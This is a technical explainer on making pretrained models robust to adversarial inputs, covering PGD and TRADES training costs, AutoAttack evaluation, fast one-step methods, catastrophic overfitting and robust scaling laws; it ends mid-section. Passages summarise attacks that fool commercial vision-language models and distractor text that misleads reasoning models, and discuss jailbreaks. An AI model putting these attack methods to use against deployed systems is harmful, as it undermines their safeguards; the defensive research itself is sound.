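# Making large pretrained models robust to adversarial inputs: what it costs, which methods combine, and where they fit

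## Adversarial examples, robust training and pretrained models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within set limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or unwanted output. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and they developed the two main defenses there. Adversarial training trains a model on altered inputs, and certification proves mathematically that no alteration within the limits can change the output. But many models now in wide use are pretrained models, large networks that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Applying either defense to these models takes a lot of computation, and in some cases it is hard even to define what applying it would mean.

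The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's pixel values by 0.007 on the input scale of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. This is the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. They moved each value up or down according to the sign of the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's error changes with that value. People cannot see the difference, but the classifier's answer changed from panda to gibbon (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*).

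Goodfellow and colleagues give a mostly arithmetic explanation of why such small changes can fool a neural network. Much of a network consists of weighted sums. If a sum has n inputs with weights of average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and, say, m = 0.01, the sum moves by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.03, because most of the noise cancels out.

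Adversarial examples also exist for text. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to maths problems. One problem asked for the chance of at least ten heads in twelve coin flips, given that the first two are heads. The right answer is 7/128, but a model answered 7/32 when a remark about how much cats sleep was added at the end. The team then tried three such additions on 225 problems with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. If a problem counts as failed when any of the three additions worked, the error rate was 4.5%, compared with 1.5% from chance variation alone. Trivia like the cat remark had no measurable effect on R1 by itself, while a misleading hint about the size of the answer doubled the errors.

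Newer models are still vulnerable, at least to adversarial images. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered pictures so that a model would describe a different scene chosen by the attacker, such as a market. They computed the changes using only freely available networks, then tested the pictures on ten leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, and making the models reason for longer did not reliably prevent it.

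### Threat models and budgets

None of these results means much without a threat model, which states what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. The commercial models above were black boxes, and the attack relied on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one network to fool others. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 93% on commercial models when the attack was built without querying the target, and up to 97% when the attacker could first probe the target with partly covered images.

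For images, the permitted changes are usually all those no larger than a perturbation budget, written ε. Size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. Take a change that moves three pixel values by 3, −4 and 0:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, giving 7.

The choice of norm matters because, at commonly used limits, each norm allows changes that the other rules out. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, common limits are 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each value move by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, and 3 in the ℓ2 norm. Moving all 150,528 values in an image by 4/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit, but the change has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, twice the ℓ2 limit. Moving a single value from 0 to 1 has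 an ℓ2 length of only 1, but it is about 64 times the ℓ∞ limit.

A norm is a crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person", but it has the great advantage that a computer can check it. Text has no equally good stand-in. Rajeev and colleagues wanted additions that preserved each problem's meaning, and they had to check this by hand. Only 60% of the successful modifications passed.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, measured under a fixed threat model, is the share that it still classifies correctly when a stated attack alters them within a stated budget.

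### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by putting an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

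In this formula, L is the loss of a model with weights θ on an input x whose correct label is y. The maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation δ in the permitted set S can cause. The expectation 𝔼 averages this worst case over the data distribution 𝒟, and the minimum is taken over the weights to make that average as small as possible. If the average were close to zero, permitted perturbations could fool the model on only a small fraction of inputs.

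Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. In practice a search called the inner attack approximates it at every training step, and the model then trains on the altered inputs as if they were ordinary data. The usual inner attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats this update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

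Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point in the permitted set if a step leaves it.

Suppose an image has just three pixel values, 120, 64 and 200, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels and a step size of 2. Earlier steps have changed the values to 123, 62 and 199, where the gradient is 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3. The step uses only the gradient's signs, so the values change by +2, −2 and +2, to 125, 60 and 201. The budget limits the first value to between 116 and 124, so the projection reduces 125 to 124. The other two are within their ranges and don't change. The next step computes a new gradient at 124, 60 and 201.

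PGD could easily get stuck on a mediocre perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy to 87.3% but gave 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. This was a large advance, although the network still misclassified more than half of the images under attack.

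### Measured and certified robustness

The 45.8% is a measurement that a stronger attack could lower, as happened with many published defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into a fixed test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An input counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

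AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 models that have no random component. The gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them, and one model fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

Part of the problem was that some defences had disabled the attack without removing the weakness. When a classifier is extremely confident, its computed gradient can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow even if adversarial examples are close by. One such model scored 79.67% against the first of the four attacks and 40.22% against all of them together. Adversarial training held up far better. The model from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, not far below their own figure, which is decent support for their conjecture. AutoAttack has since become the common test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used it to score more than 120 defences, according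 to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

Certified robustness, by contrast, rests on a proof that the output stays the same for every change to the input up to a certain size, called the certified radius. No attack within that radius can change the output, including attacks not yet invented. But a proof for ℓ2 changes of length up to 0.5 doesn't cover a change of length 0.6 or a rotated image.

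A model's true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the one measured under attack, because attacks can miss adversarial examples and proofs can fail to cover inputs that are in fact safe. Sometimes the two figures are close. One classifier of handwritten digits that Croce and Hein tested still classified 93.96% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, and a proof covered 93.32%. On CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, the provable methods of that time were well behind adversarial training.

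### Models that were not trained to classify

Everything so far relies on three properties of a classifier: it has a fixed list of classes, each input has one correct label, and every class gets a score. Having one correct label makes it clear whether an attack succeeded, and the scores give a margin between the top two classes. If "panda" scores 0.7 and "gibbon" 0.2, an attacker has to close a gap of 0.5, and a defender can prove the answer will hold by showing that the scores can't move enough to close it. Anderson and colleagues show that in one widely used kind of certificate, the radius (the size of input change the proof covers) grows directly with the gap between the top two scores.

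An image encoder has no fixed list of classes, so it has no label to get wrong. It turns a picture into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers or more that other models use as input. Many encoders come from contrastive image-text pretraining, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP. This method trains two networks on a large set of captioned pictures, one to embed the pictures and one to embed the captions. In each batch, training raises the similarity between every picture and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions. This puts pictures and captions in a shared space, where a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". A user can turn the encoder into a classifier by writing one caption per class and choosing the caption nearest the picture, but the user sets the classes and can change them at any time. An attacker doesn't need labels and can instead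 push a picture's embedding towards that of another picture or caption, which is essentially how Nie and colleagues built their attack.

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Each step resembles classification, with a fixed vocabulary as the classes and a margin between the two highest-scoring tokens. The comparison is of limited use because many continuations are acceptable at most points, and changing one token may have no important effect or may reverse the meaning of a whole answer.

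Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models make adversarial robustness harder to define, achieve and evaluate. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to block, and whether the answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. No norm limits the prompt, because a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the input was. Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't shift a word by 2/255 along a gradient, as they could a pixel value. At the time of the paper, people still found stronger attacks by hand than automated searches did.

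They also give an argument for the opposite view. A language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, which sounds simpler than a classifier's task of continuing to tell cats from guacamole. They reply that dangerous knowledge can be phrased in many ways, and that a user can split one harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. This reply seems right, but it is a stronger objection to guarantees than to partial defences.

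### Cost, combination and fit

Applying these methods to large pretrained models is difficult for three reasons. The first is the compute required. Each PGD step in the inner attack needs its own pass through the network, so adversarial training multiplies the compute used for training, which is already high for a large pretrained model.

Combining defences is also difficult. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. A developer who wants protection against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes at once, or who wants to add a second defence, has to make two training schemes work on the same set of weights, and changes that lower the loss for one may raise it for the other.

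The last issue is how robust training fits pretrained models. The min-max objective needs a loss that defines damage, and for an encoder or a language model somebody has to choose one. For an encoder, the loss might be the distance that an embedding moves, although how much movement is too much depends on the model that later uses the embedding. For a language model, it might be the probability of a particular bad answer, but this omits any bad answers that nobody listed.

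## What one step of adversarial training costs, and how to reduce it

Most of the compute in training a neural network goes to multiplying large matrices, so the forward pass is a convenient unit for comparing training methods. A forward pass computes the model's output from its input. A backward pass then computes two gradients of the loss at each layer. The gradient with respect to the layer's weights is used to update them, and the gradient with respect to the layer's input is used to continue the backward pass through the previous layer. Computing each gradient takes about as many operations as the forward pass through that layer, so a step of ordinary training takes about as much compute as three forward passes.

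A step of the inner attack changes the image and leaves the weights alone, so it needs only a forward pass and an input gradient, or 2 units. After K attack steps, the model trains on the altered images in the ordinary way. The cost relative to ordinary training is therefore

$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

With K = 10 attack steps, training takes 23/3, or about 7.7, times as much compute as standard training. With three steps it takes 3 times as much, and with one step it takes 1.7 times as much.

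*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a rougher estimate of K + 1, which counts each attack step as a whole training step. For seven attack steps, the two formulas give 5.7 and 8. Training on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes with a seven-step attack and 780 minutes without one, a ratio of 6.9, which is between the two estimates.

### The TRADES loss

A factor of 9 for ten attack steps also appears in the literature. It comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who counted the operations for a more expensive loss called TRADES. Zhang and colleagues introduced this loss in 2019 to balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy. It has two terms:

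$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the probabilities the model assigns to the classes. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. The weight β sets how much this difference counts, and Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5.

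Suppose a model gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one. The cross-entropy on the original is 0.105 and the divergence between the two outputs is 0.226, so the TRADES loss with β = 5 is about 1.24. Almost all of this loss comes from the change in the output, even though the model classifies both images correctly. The standard objective from Mądry and colleagues uses only the altered image, so its loss is 0.51.

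TRADES takes more compute because the original image also has to go through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues count 20 units for the ten attack steps and 1 for a forward pass on the original image, whose output the attack needs for comparison. Computing the loss adds 2 units for the forward passes on the two images and 4 for the backward pass through both. The total is 27 units, or 9 times the compute of ordinary training. Their code computes the output on the original image twice, so reusing it would save a unit and reduce the factor to about 8.7.

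The extra computation doesn't necessarily add much robustness. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained PreActResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with both losses and a budget of 8/255. TRADES gave 46.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.5% clean accuracy, compared with 46.2% and 79.4% for the standard loss.

### Free and Fast adversarial training

Since the inner attack accounts for 20 of the 23 units, most attempts to save time have gone after it. Free adversarial training, the method that Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids separate attack passes altogether. It works like this:

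1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and run them through the network.
2. In a single backward pass, compute the gradients for both the weights and the images.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss, and update the perturbation to raise it, keeping it within the budget.
4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then move to the next batch and start from the perturbation left over from the last one.

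Each update takes about 3 units, the same as in ordinary training. To keep the total number of updates the same, the method divides the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, by m. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, about a seventh of the time needed for training with the seven-step attack. Accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for the network from Mądry and colleagues, but clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

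The repetition has drawbacks. Each perturbation update uses a gradient computed for weights that have since changed, and a large m leaves the model with few passes through the data. As m increased from 2 to 10, clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 83.9%. Robust accuracy rose from 33.9% at m = 2 to a peak at m = 8, then fell slightly.

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack behind the panda example. Earlier attempts to train on it had mostly produced models that resisted one-step attacks but failed against PGD. Their method, Fast adversarial training, first adds random noise within the budget to each image, then takes one step along the sign of the gradient. This takes 5 units of compute, 1.7 times as much as ordinary training.

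Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, because later one-step methods are more robust for similar amounts of compute. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained about twenty methods on the same network, ResNet-18, with the same data and schedule. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time | Peak memory |
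|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s | 1.39 GB |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 s | 1.40 GB |
| Fast | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 s | 2.01 GB |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB |
| Multi-step PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB |

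The last row is the fair comparison for the one-step methods because it also uses averaged weights. N-FGSM is Fast adversarial training with more noise and without the final clipping to the budget. LIET, which removes label information during training, came within half a point of multi-step PGD and took 37% as long.

Some of these methods give inconsistent results from run to run, which the averages don't show. The robust accuracy of Fast adversarial training had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across its three runs, compared with 0.15 for multi-step PGD with averaged weights.

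### Catastrophic overfitting

The main danger of one-step training is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still correctly classifies images altered by the one-step attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the plain one-step attack. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a run with more frequent checkpoints, the drop took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch.

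This collapse would not be visible in an ordinary training log. Over 100 batches, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Even a short multi-step attack can miss the problem. After the collapse, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 was as high as 86%.

A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't reliably prevent it. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Fast adversarial training reached 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with PreActResNet-18, but zero with WideResNet-28, a larger network. The larger network correctly classified 92% of the images altered by the one-step attack, compared with 84% of clean images. On CIFAR-100, which is harder and has 100 classes, the method scored zero with three of four networks.

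Teymourian and colleagues think an attack can make images easier to classify because one-step training always uses the same step size. The model can then lower its training loss by correcting its predictions only at the points where those steps land, without becoming robust elsewhere within the budget. They call this epsilon overfitting. One of their collapsed models, trained with a budget of 8/255, scored 91% against a one-step attack of size 5/255 but only 38% against one of size 3/255. Along the direction of the attack, the loss rises near the original image and then falls again, so a full step goes past the peak.

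Pan instead argues that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. Pan compared the current weights with an exponential moving average in which each new set of weights counts for 0.05%. This average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, so it changes slowly, and the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy against ten-step PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value. Because the loss changes so little, training has almost no gradient that would bring the weights back.

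Two other papers describe the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed model loses almost all the features it had learned that are useful for more than one class. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in training data so that the model later gives a particular answer whenever the pattern appears. On this view, the model learns to respond to the one-step perturbation as it would to a planted pattern.

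These accounts are mostly compatible. A model that responds to the perturbation itself would do well at exactly the step size used in training, so its training loss would stay low while its robustness disappeared. But Pan's account describes how the weights can move away from a robust solution more than why they start to, whereas the epsilon overfitting account suggests a specific change to the attack.

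### Preventing the collapse

Adding more noise, as N-FGSM does, takes almost no extra computation, but the right amount depends on the data. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue, N-FGSM's usual settings gave 18.8% accuracy against ten-step PGD. Halving the step size raised this to 37.1%, but the same change on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%. Teymourian and colleagues point out that a method isn't really fast if it needs several training runs to find its settings, which seems fair.

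Other methods add a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear around each image, so that one step is enough to find a harmful perturbation. GradAlign does this by penalizing differences between gradients at neighbouring points. It is fairly effective on CIFAR-10, but in Pan and Yao's benchmark it took 81% as long as multi-step PGD, so it saved little time.

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues published in June 2026, adjusts the step size during training instead. To see how, treat the loss along the attack direction as a parabola. Let g be the gradient with respect to the image before a step of size α, let p be its sign, and let g′ be the gradient after the step. The ratio

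$$r = \frac{p^{\top} g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1}$$

compares the slope of the loss after the step with the slope before it. If the loss is a straight line, r is 1. The parabola's peak, where the attack does the most damage, is at

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}$$

If a step of 8 brightness levels halves the slope, then r = 0.5 and the peak is 16 levels from the start. If the step instead reverses the slope without changing its size, then r = −1 and the peak is only 4 levels from the start, so the step went too far.

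In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant equal to about 5 brightness levels. It limits the result to twice the budget and uses that limit whenever r is above 1. It also averages r over recent batches and gives every pixel value a random step between zero and α*, so the model can't adapt to a single step size.

The calculation adds almost no compute because SORA applies the estimate from past batches to the next one. It already computes g for the attack, and it gets g′ by extending the backward pass for the weight update to the input. SORA therefore uses two forward and two backward passes per batch, as Fast adversarial training does, while ten-step PGD uses 11 of each. SORA's memory use grows only with the batch size. ELLE, which penalizes curvature in the loss, took twice as long to train and used three times the memory.

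On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, the extra machinery makes little difference. SORA scored 43.8% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 44.0%, both behind the 46.2% for ten-step PGD. The gains are on harder data, and Teymourian and colleagues got them without changing SORA's settings:

- On PathMNIST, SORA scored 35.5% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM 1.9%.
- On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, SORA scored 18.6% and N-FGSM 15.5%. Clean accuracy was 57.3% and 49.4%.
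- On TinyImageNet with WideResNet-28, SORA did worse, with 14.3% against 16.6%, although its clean accuracy was six points higher.

The claim that SORA matches or beats the best fast methods in every setting is therefore too strong. Adapting the step does seem to prevent the collapse on PathMNIST, since accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2% without it.

Pan's remedy resets the weights when robust accuracy drops sharply and leaves the attack unchanged. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy against ten-step PGD on a small validation set. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with their moving average. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four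 collapsed with it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% with the reset, almost the same as multi-step PGD with averaged weights. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for multi-step PGD.

Four runs are too few to show that the problem is gone. As Pan notes, zero failures in four would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset triggered in only one of the four runs. When the threshold in that run was 10 points instead of 8, the reset came one epoch later, after the moving average had already deteriorated, and final robust accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The reset also can't rescue plain one-step training, because the moving average eventually drifts along with the weights.

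### Stopping the attack early

Multi-step attacks can also waste steps. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD with a fixed step size often ends up in a loop. For example, suppose the step size is 2 and a pixel may rise to at most 124. At 124 the gradient points down, so the pixel moves to 122, where the gradient points up and the pixel returns to 124. Once the whole image matches an earlier one, the sequence repeats forever, because the same image always produces the same gradient.

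The program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops as soon as one recurs, since a repeating sequence will never reach a new image. It also stops once the model gives a wrong answer. Neither rule can change the measured robust accuracy. With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, stopping early cut the number of steps by about 90% for four of five robust ImageNet models and by 42% for the fifth. It saved less than 2% for two of four CIFAR-100 models.

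Doldo and colleagues tested this only for evaluation, and suggest that it could also speed up training. The benefit there would probably be small, because a training attack usually ends after ten or fewer steps. For most of the ImageNet models, the median image that withstood the attack needed 70 to 90 steps before a loop appeared, and even the quickest CIFAR models needed over 30. Stopping at the first wrong answer would save more, since successful attacks typically needed only three steps, but the model would then train on weaker examples than the worst-case ones the min-max objective calls for.

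### Updating fewer weights

Developers often adapt a large pretrained model by updating only a small part of it. The most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix, which has 589,824 weights, a rank-32 LoRA trains only 49,152 new ones. LoRA saves little compute in adversarial training, however, because the attack still has to run forward and backward through the whole model. Freezing the weights saves at most the 1 unit for their gradient, so ten-step training takes at least 22 units instead of 23, a saving of about 4%. Larger savings require fewer attack steps or passes that use less compute, for instance on lower-resolution images. Language models also have their own inner attacks that use less compute.

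Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured the effect on ViT-B, an image classifier with 85 million weights that had already been trained on ImageNet. They compared full adversarial fine-tuning and LoRA with a sparse method of their own. The sparse method first runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then updates only the top 5% of the weights in the model's main layers. The results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 were:

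| Method | Weights trained | Time per step | Peak memory | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2 million | 1.118 s | 6.55 GiB | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.7 million | 1.629 s | 6.13 GiB | 79.5% | 38.6% |
| Sparse | 3.1 million | 1.114 s | 5.58 GiB | 82.6% | 41.6% |

LoRA was 46% slower than full fine-tuning, probably because its extra matrices add work to every pass, including those of the attack. The sparse method took the same time as full fine-tuning, since it computes the gradient for all the weights and then discards most of it. Over 40 epochs, the sparse method would save about a minute, but its preliminary epoch takes about seven minutes.

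The memory savings are modest, at 6% for LoRA and 15% for the sparse method, because most of the memory in this test went to activations. These are the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, and updating fewer weights doesn't remove them. The sparse method saves the memory used for stored gradients and the optimizer's running records for each weight, and that saving grows with the size of the model. Wang and colleagues calculate that with Adam, a common optimizer that keeps two records per weight, it would be at least 4.5 GiB for ViT-H, a much larger version of the same model.

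Which weights to update matters more than how many. Training a random 5% of the weights gave 11.9% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 25.4% when the weights were chosen by their gradients on clean images and 44.4% when the sparse method selected them. On TinyImageNet, LoRA's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.9%, compared with 14.3% for the sparse method and 14.9% for full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the sparse method had a small lead over full fine-tuning with one pretrained transformer, but it was two to three points behind with the other two that Wang and colleagues tested, ViT-S and Swin-B.

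## The total cost of training robust image models from scratch

A ten-step inner attack makes each training step take about eight or nine times as much compute. The total also depends on the size of the model and the number of training images, both of which need to be larger for robust training. A robust classifier has to give the right answer for every image in a small box around the original, not just for the original. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can move by as many as 8 levels in either direction. Separating these boxes takes a more complicated function than separating single points, and therefore a larger network. It also takes more training images, because a network can learn to withstand attacks on the images it was trained on but not on new ones.

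Using more compute without adding much data improves robustness only a little. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They varied the network size, loss, number of attack steps and training length, and gave some of the networks a million extra images from an image generator. They then fitted a curve to the best run at each level of compute and found that robust accuracy grew as compute raised to the power of 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to only about 61.4%.

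This curve is probably too pessimistic, because CIFAR-10 has just 50,000 training images and even the runs with synthetic data had only a million more. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra compute helped more when they added the synthetic images. They also got only 59.92% robust accuracy from a published recipe with a reported 63.58%, and their best model reached 60.14%.

### A scaling law for robust training

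A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using up to 100 million synthetic images per run. Written out, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

Here L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack, N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far the statistics of a set of synthetic images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The terms containing N and D shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The term containing E sets a minimum loss that a larger network or dataset cannot reduce, and this minimum rises as the synthetic images get worse.

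The fitting went as follows:

1. The team trained eight WideResNets, a common type of image classifier, with 6 to 316 million weights. They trained each one on five sets of 5 to 100 million images from their best generator, which had an FID of 1.65.
2. They fitted A, B, E, α and β to these runs, leaving out small networks trained on large datasets, which did worse than the formula predicts. Putting them back in changed the values only slightly.
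3. They held those values fixed and fitted ζ and ε to runs on images of three other qualities.
4. They checked the formula on images of two further qualities that they had kept out of the fitting, and it predicted the losses accurately.

The fitted values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. The formula fitted poorly when the team included their worst images, which had an FID of 35.5, so they also fitted a more complex version that covers them.

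Their largest model had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct, with an FID of about 1.75. For this model the formula gives

$$L \approx 0.06 + 0.07 + 0.56 = 0.70$$

after rounding. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives about 73%. The real model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

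The team found that training takes close to 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, which comes to 1.4 × 10²¹ for this model.

Further progress takes so much compute because the exponents are small. Halving the part of the loss due to network size takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the part due to the dataset takes about 20 times as many images. Doing both would take roughly 370 times as much compute and raise robust accuracy by only about five points.

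The law also helped make better use of a fixed compute budget. It implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training data. With the same compute, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59%. A smaller network also takes less compute to run, and halving the network from its optimal size adds only about 10% to the training compute.

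### The CIFAR-10 record

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for the network from Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. That record appears to have lasted. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 model as first on RobustBench, and *VanillaBench* (July 2026) used 98 CIFAR-10 models from the same leaderboard, none more recent than 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have mostly stopped submitting models.

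### The predicted plateau

As the network and the dataset grow without limit, the loss falls to a floor. This floor is 0.56 for the best synthetic images in the study, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 84%, and 0.48 for perfect images (an FID of zero), which corresponds to about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90%, which is also their estimate of human performance, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited data. That is about 700 million times the compute of their record run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

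The plateau at about 90% is a long extrapolation, because the formula assumes a floor on the loss and no run came near 90%. The more complex formula puts the floor for perfect images at 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 87%. That conversion is a line fitted to models with much higher losses. The slow rate of improvement is better supported, since it describes the range the team measured and their different ways of fitting the data largely agree on it.

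### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their original labels. AutoAttack counts any answer that differs from the original label as wrong, which assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what the image shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong, and to rate their confidence as low or high. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence.

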